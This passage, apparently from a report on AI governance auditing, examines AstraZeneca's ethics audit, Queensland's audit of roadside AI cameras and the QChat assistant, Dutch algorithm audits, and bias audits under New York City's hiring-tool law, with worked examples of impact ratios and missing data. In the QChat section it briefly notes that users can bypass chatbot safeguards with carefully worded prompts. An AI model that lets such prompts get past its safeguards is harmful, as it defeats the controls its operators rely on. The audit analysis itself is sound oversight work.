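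Nomination tends to select projects that comply, even when nobody cheats. During the audit, some parts of AstraZeneca were still unaware of the compliance document. A manager who doesn't know the principles exist is unlikely to put a project forward for an audit against them, and that project is also among the most likely to have ignored them. Any failures the in-depth reviews found were real, but the reviews support findings only about the projects the auditors saw, not about AstraZeneca's AI as a whole.

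The auditors could have reduced the problem by building their own rough list of AI projects, as a completeness check requires, and choosing some of the projects from it. The list would have taken time to build and would have had gaps, because AstraZeneca had never kept an AI inventory (the public sector in Queensland, Australia, also lacked one). But even a partial list gives auditors some cases that the auditee did not pick.

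### Disagreement over AI and over risk

The inventory was missing partly because staff could not agree on what belonged in it. The internal audit department wanted a broad definition of AI, so that risks would not go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad definition would add layers of control to methods the company had used safely for years. "We are not doing any AI projects", one manager objected, describing the team's work as large-scale analytics with standard statistical techniques.

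Mökander and colleagues recall "countless meetings" about how to define AI. They came to see the problem as a trade-off between a definition's precision, how easy it is to apply and how well it carries over to other cases. AstraZeneca stopped trying to define AI and instead listed the capabilities that brought a system within the rules, with examples. The rules covered an automated statistical test that helps assign patients to the arms of a clinical trial, because its result affects people, but not a statistical test that a researcher runs while analysing data.

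This is a sensible way to set the scope of the rules, since the same calculation can be harmless in one use and consequential in another, but it makes an inventory harder to compile. A search of the company's software can find every program that runs a certain test, but it can't show which results inform decisions about patients. Only the people doing the work know that, and some of them would prefer that the rules not cover their work.

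The company then sorted the systems covered by the rules into low, medium and high risk, according to the harm they could do to people or to the organisation and how far they acted without human judgement. Departments again differed, this time in how they understood risk. Staff in research and development, many of whom work with patients or their data, thought of risks to patients, and some took "AI ethics" to mean only privacy. Commercial staff tended to think of financial or contractual risks.

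Differences in how teams rate risk matter to an auditor because the risk level determined how much scrutiny a system got. If a sales team rates a system "low" because little money is at stake, and a research team rates another "low" because no patient could come to harm, the two records look identical but rest on different judgements. An auditor who checks only that each system received the review its level requires would pass both. A better check would be to have one person rate a sample of systems again, without seeing the original ratings, and compare the results.

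The two papers on the case suggest different remedies. Both separate compliance assurance, which compares an organisation or its systems with laws and regulations, from risk assurance, which uses open questions to examine how a system works or how a department manages its risks. Mökander and Floridi would standardise compliance audits across the company and adapt risk audits to each business area. Mökander and colleagues note that laws vary so much between countries and sectors that a single compliance standard for a multinational is not always feasible. They would use a harmonised risk audit in every part of the company, with room for local managers to justify their choices. Under either approach, the ratings are comparable only if the departments first agree on whose harm counts.

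### Recording what developers do

The finished documents record little of arguments like these. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu criticises ethics-based audits, including AstraZeneca's, for starting from a fixed list of principles and taking place after the developers have made their choices. By then the auditor may not be able to learn which alternatives the developers considered, or why they rejected them.

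Wu spent October to December 2023 with a small AI team at a Swiss-Maltese foundation that trains diplomats. The team was building a system to transcribe and summarise conference sessions, and it consulted a linguist and a debater to decide what a summary should contain. The linguist divided conversations into questions and answers, and the debater divided the answers into key points and supporting facts. The system's summaries followed this structure. Version-control software, which tracks changes to a program, would record the new code but not the debater's part in it.

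The team's manager also worried that the system's chatbot could mistake a politician's personal remark for a country's official position. He treated this as a performance problem and never called it an ethical one. An auditor who searched the team's records for words such as "ethics" or "fairness" would probably have missed this concern.

Wu proposes that a social scientist or ethicist work inside the development team and keep an ethnographic audit trail, which would record in chronological order what was decided, who influenced each decision and which options were dropped. This record would be kept alongside the automatic log of technical changes. Auditors could later use it as evidence, and it might reveal risks that the principles do not cover. Wu also hopes that the observer's presence would encourage developers to discuss ethics more often.

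That last benefit also weakens the method as a source of evidence. An observer who changes the team's behaviour can't record how the team would have behaved otherwise, and may later be reluctant to report that the discussions achieved little. In the study behind the proposal, Wu was already both observer and developer, as a paid intern at the foundation who wrote instructions for one of the models. Wu found that this help with programming was what secured access, and that people with more technical skill got more of it, so an auditor who gained access in the same way would end up auditing their own work.

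Keeping the trail would also take a lot of labor. One full-time observer would work perhaps 1,700 hours a year and cover a single team, while AstraZeneca's entire audit took 2,000 hours. Wu concedes that the method scales badly and recommends it for new, fast-moving or high-stakes fields such as health. When Wu proposed it, nobody had tested it as an audit method, and it was unclear how an observer should decide which of thousands of small changes to describe in full.

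The expense could be justified for one high-risk medical system. For most other systems, a design history file like the one in Google's procedure would provide some of the benefit, if developers also recorded what they rejected and whom they consulted. Developers' notes are less candid than an outsider's but cost far less. Neither method would have solved AstraZeneca's inventory problem, because someone still has to choose which team to observe.

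### How typical the case was

Most of what happened at AstraZeneca was common at the time. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people who worked on such audits, at 23 organisations in seven countries, between April and August 2022. Ten of the organisations audited governance only, five audited algorithms, four did both and four sold auditing software. The auditors described clients without basic inventories of their models, and many could not find out where data had come from or who had made a decision. One said that clients were "nowhere near ready to perform audits". The auditors' reports went almost entirely to readers inside the client company.

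AstraZeneca's audit was still among the less intensive. Schiff and colleagues found that the two most common audit activities were identifying risks and checking models, although auditors could check models thoroughly only if the client shared its model and data. AstraZeneca's criterion was more ambitious than most. The audits in the interview study concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, while AstraZeneca's also covered accountability and benefit to society.

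The interviews cannot show how common these problems were across the industry. Schiff and colleagues found their interviewees through LinkedIn, company websites and personal contacts, and about a third of the 100 people they approached took part. Auditors may also tend to blame their clients when an audit goes badly. Still, people at 23 organisations had little reason to make up the same reports of missing inventories, and their accounts match what Mökander and Floridi saw inside a company being audited.

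The weak documentation standards in the 2026 trial by Kim and colleagues suggest that poor record-keeping persisted. AstraZeneca has reorganised. Its data chief, Dummann, told the trade publication CDO Magazine in an undated interview that the company governs AI as part of its data governance, is giving its business areas more responsibility, and is "still evolving how we manage risk and approvals".

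Dummann also described a group that speeds up reviews of new uses of AI, since processes that once took weeks or months now have to take hours or days. Staff used to deal with separate groups for privacy, security and AI governance, and CDO Magazine reports that the company is combining their reviews into one assessment. Faster reviews may leave an auditor with less detailed records of why the company approved a system. But if staff have to file the single assessment for every AI system, the forms would give the next auditor the start of an inventory, although it would omit any systems that nobody recognised as AI.

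## Queensland's audit of AI ethics risk, 2025

AstraZeneca commissioned its own audit, and its business areas chose the projects that the auditors reviewed in depth. State auditors are more independent. The Queensland Audit Office, which audits the Australian state's public sector, has its own legal powers, chooses what to audit and reports to the state parliament.

The Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025) covers two departments. The Department of Customer Services, Open Data and Small and Family Business (the customer services department) writes the rules on AI for the whole state government. The Department of Transport and Main Roads uses AI, and the auditors looked at two of its systems: roadside cameras that detect drivers who are using a phone or not wearing a seatbelt, and QChat, a chat assistant for public servants.

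The auditors interviewed staff, analysed data from both systems, consulted two subject experts, and read policies, correspondence and performance reports. The auditors gave "reasonable assurance", the higher of the two usual levels, but only about how the departments managed ethical risks. They did not assess whether either system was ethical. Auditor-General Rachel Vagg told a parliamentary committee that they did not examine any code (Queensland Parliament, *Public Briefing*, 2025, transcript).

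### Which norms were binding

The main requirements came from the Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence governance policy* (2024), which took effect in September 2024. Agencies must evaluate AI through a consistent, evidence-based process that includes an ethical framework. They must also set up governance based on ISO 38507, an international standard on how an organisation's leaders should govern its use of AI. In practice, this governance means keeping someone accountable, creating an oversight body and managing the risks. Queensland was the first Australian jurisdiction to make the standard compulsory for its public sector.

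The policy left the choice of ethical framework open, but the government offered its own form, the Foundational AI Risk Assessment (FAIRA). The Queensland Government's *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment framework* (2024) includes a components analysis, in which staff describe the system, how people use it and what it could affect, followed by a values assessment against ethical principles and a part on controls. Staff also record who contributed and how many hours they spent. An auditor would have good reason to doubt the answers if this record showed that one person had completed the form in 20 minutes.

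FAIRA covers all eight of Australia's voluntary AI Ethics Principles, which the federal government published in 2019. The 2024 policy itself named only transparency and accountability.

FAIRA was optional, so a department without one had not necessarily broken the policy. An appendix to the Queensland Government's guideline allowed agencies to use a different assessment framework if they explained and justified the choice. The auditors therefore had to establish that the transport department had no equivalent either.

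They turned these norms into six audit criteria. One, whether the transport department uses an ethical framework to evaluate its AI, can almost be answered yes or no. Others, such as whether the government's policies are "evidence-based, clear, and user-friendly", require judgement.

### A sound design, not yet applied

The auditors concluded that the customer services department had designed an effective policy. It matched national and international frameworks, the department had consulted other departments, and FAIRA prompted staff to consider vulnerable groups. The auditors also found that the guidance did not specify when to complete a FAIRA, how often to repeat it or whether to apply it to systems already in use. Some agencies found the form too complex for low-risk systems, and agencies that preferred their own framework had no advice on which principles to include.

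"Effective" here describes the policy as written. The customer services department had no plan for evaluating the policy and, according to the auditors, too little information to tell whether it was meeting its objectives. The department didn't know which AI systems agencies were using, because its standard reporting on digital systems left out AI.

The finding on the transport department was much less favourable. The department had no department-wide AI policy and no inventory of its AI systems, the same gap the auditors found at AstraZeneca. It had not checked its governance against ISO 38507 or completed an ethical risk assessment for either the cameras or QChat. The cameras had an oversight board, named risk owners and records of key decisions, but QChat had no comparable governance within the department.

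The Queensland auditors had access to internal records and staff, unlike the researchers who studied the Dutch visa system from public documents. The department also accepted the finding that assessments were missing and promised to carry them out. An organisation has little reason to admit that it lacks a document it could produce, so this is probably the best-supported finding in the audit.

The finding covers two systems in one department, so it does not show how many other departments skipped their assessments. Darren Brown, the assistant auditor-general, told the committee that no complete register of government AI existed, so his team looked for places where it could see AI in use. The team picked the transport department partly because other agencies also used QChat, which made the lessons more widely useful.

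The committee's chair, James Lister, said a register could also miss AI that a department acquires "by osmosis", when a supplier adds it to software the department already uses. Vagg replied that agencies' inventories should include such components. Purchase records alone won't reveal them, since the department bought nothing new.

### What the camera figures reveal

A vendor owns and runs the camera system under a contract with the transport department. The AI assesses each photo and filters out those unlikely to show an offence. A vendor employee checks every photo the AI flags and refers possible offences to the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people review each one and decide whether to issue a fine. The driver can contest the fine in court.

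The Queensland Audit Office published the number of cases at each step in 2024. The percentages below follow from those numbers.

| Step | Number | Share of previous step | Share of all AI assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments by the AI | 208.4 million | – | 100% |
| Reviewed by the vendor's staff | 2.7 million | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Reviewed by the revenue office | 137,000 | 5.1% | 0.066% |
| Fines issued | 114,000 | 83% | 0.055% |

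About one AI assessment in 1,800 led to a fine. This rate is approximate because the AI can assess the same photo once for a phone and once for a seatbelt, and the fines include some that the authorities later withdrew.

The vendor's staff reviewed 2.7 million assessments and discarded about 2.56 million, or 95 percent. The revenue office rejected another 23,000. Only about 4 in every 100 flagged assessments ended in a fine, which looks poor as a test of the AI alone, but over-flagging is acceptable in a filter whose output people review. The Queensland Audit Office notes that the high volume of vendor reviews lets people check more of the AI's work while its accuracy improves.

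The revenue office rejected 17 percent of the 137,000 cases, which is also evidence that the human reviews have some effect. If it had approved them all, an auditor might suspect its staff of rubber-stamping.

False alarms intrude on people's privacy even when no fine follows, because a stranger at a private company looks at a photo taken inside someone's car. Software crops the photos to hide irrelevant details, but this only reduces the intrusion.

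The figures don't show that the 114,000 fines were right. Lister told the committee about constituents with a medical reason not to wear a seatbelt. Police had accepted their doctors' letters for years, but after the cameras arrived the drivers apparently needed a new form. In such a case, the AI and every reviewer could correctly identify an unfastened belt, and the fine could still be unfair. The number of fines withdrawn or overturned in court would be better evidence, but the published total does not separate these out.

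These numbers, which the Queensland Audit Office presents as statistics on the program's accuracy, cover only one kind of error. They don't count any offences among the 205.7 million assessments the AI filtered out. If one in 10,000 of those assessments was a real offence, the AI would have missed about 20,600 offences and the program would have caught roughly 85 percent of the total (treating every fine as a real offence). If the rate was one in 1,000, the AI would have missed about 206,000 and the program would have caught only 36 percent, but all four published numbers would be the same.

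To estimate how many offences the AI missed, reviewers have to check a sample of the photos it filtered out. The sample must be large because offences are rare. If reviewers drew 10,000 of these assessments at random and found no offence, they could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 3 in 10,000. The AI could still have missed some 62,000 offences.

The transport department runs a weekly audit to check that the AI's results agree with human assessments and meet accuracy standards. Tony Guerrero, a director at the Queensland Audit Office, told the committee that the results also help to train the model. Checking flagged photos can reveal mistakes by the vendor's reviewers, but the audit can detect missed offences only if staff also check filtered-out photos. In that case, it would be the only control in the program that could do so.

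The auditors analysed the department's accuracy calculation but did not publish the result or how staff choose the photos, so readers cannot tell what the weekly control can detect.

### QChat's logs and who read them

The customer services department launched QChat in February 2024, using OpenAI models supplied through Microsoft. By the end of June 2025, public servants had held 383,000 conversations with it. The transport department, which had 3,020 active users, accounted for 72,000 of them.

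These counts come from the system's logs, which provided evidence of how much staff used QChat. A log works as a control only if someone reads it, knows what to look for and acts on what they find.

The customer services department gave each agency a dashboard showing user activity and summaries of the types of conversation. The transport department did not use its dashboard to monitor staff or spot new risks. The customer services department separately logged and monitored more revealing data on content safety, but had not shared it with other agencies.

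As a result, one department had information about how staff used QChat, while another was responsible for that use. If QChat's filters blocked 12 requests from one transport employee in a week, the customer services department could see the pattern, but the employee's manager would never learn of it, even though the transport department is responsible for how its staff use QChat.

Sharing the content safety data would help with this case, but perhaps not with a more ordinary one, such as an employee pasting a driver's medical file into QChat and asking for a summary. A filter for harmful content may let that request through because it is politely worded. Guerrero told the committee that QChat has some controls against uploading protected information, but that staff could still enter it in their prompts. Someone would probably have to read a sample of conversations to find such cases, which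 intrudes on staff privacy and needs its own rules.

An auditor testing whether monitoring works would ask who reviews the dashboard, how often, what they treat as a warning sign and what they did about past warnings. The transport department had no monitoring procedure to test. It relied mainly on QChat's built-in safeguards, which block many harmful requests, but experts have shown that users can get around such safeguards with carefully worded prompts. The department had also not used an option to give QChat up-to-date information about the department, which could have made the answers more accurate.

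In August 2024 the department's own security assessment recommended an AI policy, staff training and procedures for privacy and security breaches. About a year later, at the time of the audit, the department had not carried out all of these measures. It had introduced a training course, but few staff took it.

### Why privacy and security assessments were not enough

The transport department had completed privacy impact assessments for the cameras, and these also touched on information security, discrimination and accountability. It had assessed QChat's information security. Both kinds of assessment are useful, but neither starts from the full range of ways a system can harm people.

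The table applies Australia's eight principles to the cameras. The questions are examples, and the last column lists the relevant measures that the Queensland Audit Office described.

| Principle | A question about the cameras | Existing measures |
|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | Do they prevent enough injuries to justify photographing so many drivers? | None described |
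| Human-centred values | Do they respect drivers' rights and autonomy? | None described beyond the privacy measures |
| Fairness | Does the AI flag or miss some groups of drivers more often? | Privacy assessments that considered discrimination; human review |
| Privacy protection and security | Who sees photos of people who did nothing wrong? | Privacy assessments, cropping, contract terms |
| Reliability and safety | How many offences does the AI miss? | Weekly audits, performance targets |
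| Transparency and explainability | Do drivers know that an AI selected their photo? | None described |
| Contestability | Can a driver with a medical exemption easily challenge a fine? | Appeal to a court |
| Accountability | Who answers for errors when a vendor runs the AI? | Oversight board, risk owners, quarterly vendor meetings |

The Queensland Audit Office says that without a full assessment, the department does not know whether it has identified and managed all the ethical risks, even though most rows list some measure. The department therefore can't be sure that it lacked only a form and not safeguards. For the cameras, a full assessment might have confirmed that most of the existing controls were adequate.

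The case for an ethical risk assessment is stronger for QChat. If an officer relies on a wrong answer from QChat when deciding on someone's licence, that person may lose it unfairly even though every security control has worked. The auditors wanted an assessment that also covered QChat's effects on decisions, services and staff.

### The department's reply and the position in late 2026

Sally Stannard, the transport department's director-general, replied that both systems were in place before the government issued its AI policy. This is true, and QChat preceded the policy by about seven months. The timing explains why nobody used an ethical framework before launch, but not why both systems still lacked an assessment 12 months after the policy took effect.

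The reply has some merit, because the auditors found that the government had never said whether to apply FAIRA to existing systems. But the policy required agencies to evaluate risk across the AI lifecycle, which includes the period when a camera is issuing assessments every day. The department accepted the recommendations addressed to it and promised to complete a FAIRA for both systems by 31 December 2025.

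The customer services department has since rewritten the rules. The Queensland Government's *Artificial intelligence governance policy* (2026), in force since August 2026, requires agencies to prepare a FAIRA or an agreed equivalent and to align with all eight principles. Under the policy, a FAIRA does not replace privacy, security or human rights assessments. An auditor can now treat a missing FAIRA as a breach unless the agency produces the agreed equivalent.

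The other requirement became weaker. Agencies once had to base their AI governance on ISO 38507, but now they must establish it "with regard to" the standard. An agency could arguably satisfy this by considering the standard and then departing from it, which would make a breach harder for an auditor to prove. The new policy also sets no deadline for assessing systems already in use.

In the same month, the Queensland Government published a shorter form for low-risk trials, the *Foundational artificial intelligence risk assessment* (2026), known as FAIRA LITE. It also fills the gap on timing with guidance that staff should update an assessment when, for example, the system gets a new model, its users change significantly or the law changes. The short form is not available for systems used in law enforcement or across the whole government, so both the cameras and QChat need the full version.

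The customer services department had promised these changes for "Q4 2026", but its letter does not specify whether this meant the calendar year or the financial year, which in Queensland ends in June. August 2026 was early by the calendar year but about two months late by the financial year, which makes the promise hard to audit.

It is unclear whether the Department of Transport and Main Roads completed the two assessments. The vision statement in its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* includes "ethical AI adoption", but stating that aim doesn't show that anyone assessed the cameras or QChat. The department promised to monitor QChat by the end of 2025, once it had the content safety data. Its broader work on central AI governance is due by early 2027.

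Outside checks on these promises are limited. The Queensland Audit Office follows up its recommendations using what audited bodies report about themselves, and its 2025 follow-up covered audits only up to 2023–24. The parliamentary committee held one briefing, with only the auditors, although Vagg suggested it might also want to hear from the agencies.

The customer services department plans to collect agencies' FAIRA forms to learn which AI systems the agencies use. This should produce a much better list than it had in 2025, although the forms would then have missed both of the systems the auditors examined.

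### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

Before Queensland's audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit had taken a different approach. The Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the court wrote its own in consultation with government bodies. *Understanding algorithms* (2021) presents the resulting framework, which also covers ethics. It links each risk to audit questions and to the aspects of an algorithm that auditors should test. The EUROSAI IT Working Group, a network of European state auditors, includes the framework in its collection.

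The court defined an algorithm broadly, as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows to analyse data. A simple statistical program therefore falls within the scope whether or not anyone calls it AI, which avoids the argument that delayed AstraZeneca's inventory.

The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covers nine algorithms that the court selected through a risk analysis, each from a different government organisation. They ranged from simple programs that help send traffic fines to the right address to ones that partly automate decisions on housing benefit. Six of the nine failed to meet basic requirements, but this rate does not apply to Dutch government algorithms in general because the court chose the nine for their risk.

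The Dutch audit also tested IT general controls, such as those over who can access or change a system. Queensland's auditors excluded the departments' broader IT controls from their scope, which weakens any conclusions drawn from the camera figures. For example, if a vendor employee raised the AI's flagging threshold without a second person's approval, the number of flagged photos might halve overnight, and many more offences might go undetected. The annual totals would not show when the change happened or who made it.

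The two audits also support different kinds of conclusions. The Dutch auditors applied one set of requirements to nine algorithms, so they could report which ones passed. Queensland's auditors examined whether a department followed its government's policy, so they learned more about why safeguards were missing, such as unclear guidance on older systems. But the Dutch auditors judged the algorithms against requirements they had written themselves. Consulting the government bodies first reduces this problem but does not remove it.

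The Dutch auditors also considered the effects of withdrawing an algorithm. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, and the auditors warned that this left staff with more manual work and fewer alerts to possible misuse. An ethical risk assessment of Queensland's cameras would similarly need to compare them with what police officers would catch or miss at the roadside.

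DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024) reports that by October 2024 the Dutch court had counted 433 AI systems that central government was using or had tested, that about half had no proper risk assessment and that only 5 percent appeared in the public register of algorithms. Queensland's auditors could not have calculated such shares for their state, because nobody had a complete list of its AI systems.

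## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools, 2023 to 2026

New York City relies on private auditors, whereas the Dutch and Queensland auditors worked for public bodies that chose which systems to examine. Since July 2023, employers in the city may use certain automated hiring tools only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year, and employers must publish a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues call the city's rule the world's first law requiring bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

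The city required the audits and prescribed the calculation, so auditors don't have to work out what "fair" should mean, as AstraZeneca's auditors had to. They compare a tool's results for different groups of applicants, and don't need to read its code, its design documents or the employer's ethics principles.

### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers hiring and promotion tools that produce a simple output, such as a score or a recommendation, and "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and its 2023 rules define that phrase. A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

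Under this definition, an employer who gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight and three other criteria 20 percent each needs an audit, but one who gives the score and an interview 50 percent each does not, even though the score counts for more. Outsiders can't see these weights, so in practice each employer decides whether the law applies to it.

Before using a covered tool, the employer must post the date of the latest audit, a summary of its results and the date it began using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will do so and which characteristics the tool assesses. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if one is available. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to "opt out", but the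 rules state that employers need not offer an alternative.

The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. The rules give the auditor no right to any particular data. In the city's example, the vendor collects applicant records from several employers and passes them to the auditor, who therefore depends on the auditee for nearly all the evidence.

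An employer who breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year.

### Selection rates, scoring rates and impact ratios

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who moved forward. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of the group that scored above the median of all applicants. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get its impact ratio. The auditor calculates these figures separately for the sexes, for seven racial and ethnic categories, and for the 14 combinations of the two.

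*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 men and 40 women advance, the selection rates are 50 and 40 percent. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.80.

This result is exactly at the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which comes from US federal guidelines of 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

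If 39 women had advanced instead of 40, the ratio would have been 0.78, below the threshold. With only 100 applicants of each sex, a gap of ten points or more would occur by chance about one time in six if the tool treated men and women alike. With 1,000 of each and the same rates, the ratio would still be 0.80, but a gap that large would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, such as four-fifths, that a tool must meet. One of the sample audits in the city's rules, for an invented tool that scores "culture fit", includes an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although other laws against discrimination would still apply. The bias audit is therefore closer to a measurement than to an audit in the usual sense, because the auditor has no standard for judging the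 ratio. Compliance with the audit requirement depends only on whether the ratios were measured properly and published.

The scoring rate can also hide disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, then 16 percent of the men and 4 percent of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25. The published summary would still show 1.00. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores, since employers set their own cut-offs.

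### Applicants of unknown sex

Many applicants don't state their sex or race. The rules require the auditor to leave them out of the calculation and report how many there were. Suppose 20 more people, all of unknown sex, applied in the example with 100 men and 100 women, and 10 of them advanced. The table shows how the women's impact ratio would change if the sex of these 20 people were known.

| The 20 applicants of unknown sex | Men's selection rate | Women's selection rate | Impact ratio |
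|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as the rules require | 50 of 100 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 0.80 |
| Women advanced, men rejected | 50 of 110 (45%) | 50 of 110 (45%) | 1.00 |
| Both outcomes split evenly by sex | 55 of 110 (50%) | 45 of 110 (41%) | 0.82 |
| Men advanced, women rejected | 60 of 110 (55%) | 40 of 110 (36%) | 0.67 |

The 20 unknown applicants are only 9 percent of the total here, but they could change the result from no gap to one well past the four-fifths threshold, while the published ratio would be 0.80 in every case. The summary also need not report how many of the 20 advanced, so a reader could not reconstruct this table.

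### What 116 published audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every bias audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law. They knew of no public register at the department, so the six researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. Finding one audit on an auditor's site sometimes led them to several more. They saved permanent copies because some employers overwrote old audits by posting new ones at the same web address.

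By early November 2024 the researchers had 44 reports from 31 organisations. A report can cover several tools or jobs, so they counted 116 separate audits. Two of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights organisation that had already called for more meaningful audits. The research team published its data and code, so others can check the counts.

At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53 percent of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, and none came from comparing men with women as a whole. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths that of a group of white applicants. The rest showed few clear trends.

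An audit that compares 14 combinations of race and sex has many chances to produce a low ratio, and some of the groups are tiny, so the 53 percent figure does not mean that half of the tools discriminate. The rules let auditors leave out the impact ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, as long as the summary gives the group's size and rate and explains the omission. Auditors often used this exception for Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants, which avoided some meaningless ratios but also removed these groups from the comparison.

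An impact ratio should never exceed 1, because the formula set by law divides by the highest rate. But 54 percent of the audits contained a ratio above 1, because auditors interpreted the formula differently and chose different comparison groups.

### How far missing data could move the results

In 83 percent of the audits, the auditor reported that the sex or race of some applicants was missing. Several audits had far more applicants with missing data than with complete data. To find out how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate that each group could have had. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and there are *x* applicants of unknown identity, then:

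*s* / (*a* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them. The upper limit is the rate if they all belonged to the group and advanced. For the women in the example, the limits are 40 of 120 (33 percent) and 60 of 120 (50 percent). Dividing these limits by the men's published rate of 50 percent gives an impact ratio between 0.67 and 1.00.

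Where audits disclosed the number of applicants whose sex or race was unknown, 70 percent of the impact ratios had a lower limit below 0.8. This share is a worst case rather than an estimate, because the unknown applicants cannot all belong to every group at once, and it includes ratios that were already below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the known ones, the share fell to 28 percent. They doubted this assumption too, based on research on how employers collect such data.

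The two percentages are far apart because nobody knows which groups the missing applicants belong to. Neither percentage measures how many tools disadvantage a group, but both are high enough that a published ratio slightly above 0.8 deserves little confidence when many applicants are missing from it. Auditors could narrow the limits by reporting how many of the missing applicants advanced, which the law does not require.

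Other gaps clearly broke the rules or made the figures hard to use. In 86 percent of the audits, the researchers could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 62 percent, they could not identify the job. Without a version number for the tool, they often could not tell whether a change between the 2023 and 2024 results came from the software or from the applicants. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

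### Test data and pooled data

An audit normally has to use historical data, which comes from the tool's real use. An employer may use test data if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, but the rules do not define that phrase. Of the reports, 75 percent used historical data and 16 percent used test data. Gerchick and colleagues could not tell what data the other 9 percent used.

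One of the audits with test data used applicant scores from a random number generator. Random scores give every group roughly the same rate whatever the real tool does, so the result is not evidence about the tool. Another audit's test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

Historical data can also mislead, because the rules let auditors pool records from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own records or has never used the tool. For example, a large employer might contribute records for 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with 500 of each advancing, while a small employer contributes records for 100 men, of whom 50 advanced, and 100 women, of whom 20 advanced. The small employer's own impact ratio is 0.40. In the pooled data, 550 of 1,100 men and 520 of 1,100 women advanced, so the ratio is 0.95, and the small employer may post that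 figure on its website.

Readers usually can't tell how much of an audit describes the employer that posted it. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, all carried out by DCI Consulting Group, and some of the same results appeared to be in more than one audit. Gerchick and colleagues could not establish why, though pooling data from several employers would be a lawful explanation.

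Some auditors and vendors nevertheless drew broad conclusions. One dashboard showed every result for a tool in green, for "clear", based on test data alone. BABL AI, the firm where Lam and colleagues work, stated whether tools had "passed" its standards, even in audits where demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. However, an employer whose tool failed could stop using it and publish nothing, so the lack of published failures is weaker evidence of leniency than it may seem.

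### The records needed to recompute a result

The rules specify what a summary must contain but not which applicant records the auditor must receive. The table lists what an auditor would need, judging by the calculations in the rules and the weaknesses Gerchick and colleagues found.

| Record for each applicant | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Identifier, job and date of application | Whether the file contains each application once and covers the stated period |
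| Name of the employer, if the data are pooled | Whether one employer's ratio differs from the pooled ratio |
| Sex and race as the applicant gave them, including blanks | The size of each group and the number of unknown applicants |
| The tool's version and its output | The median and the scoring rates, and whether the tool changed during the period |
| The cut-off in force at the time | The impact ratio at the threshold the employer really used |
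| Whether the applicant advanced, and who decided | The selection rate, and how often recruiters overruled the tool |

Someone who has only an audit's summary can confirm an impact ratio by dividing one published rate by another, and can check whether the tables agree with each other. One of the sample audits in the city's rules lists 408 Hispanic applicants, of whom 204 advanced. Its breakdown by sex covers 395 of them, of whom 172 advanced. The remaining 13 applicants cannot include the other 32 who advanced. If the breakdown is right, the Hispanic impact ratio is 0.84, not the 0.97 in the table. The sample's figures are invented, but Gerchick and colleagues found real audits in which a selection rate did not match the counts printed beside it.

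A summary can also be internally consistent but wrong. Suppose that 130 women had applied in the earlier example, but the employer's export to the auditor left out 30 whom the tool had rejected. The women's true selection rate would be 40 of 130, or 31 percent, and the impact ratio would be 0.62. The summary would show 100 women, a selection rate of 40 percent and an impact ratio of 0.80, and the auditor could not detect the omission from those figures alone.

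To detect it, the auditor needs a completeness check against a separate count, such as the log of applications in the employer's recruitment system.

### Employers that published nothing

About five months after the law took effect, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audit reports and notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 percent) and notices from 13 (3 percent).

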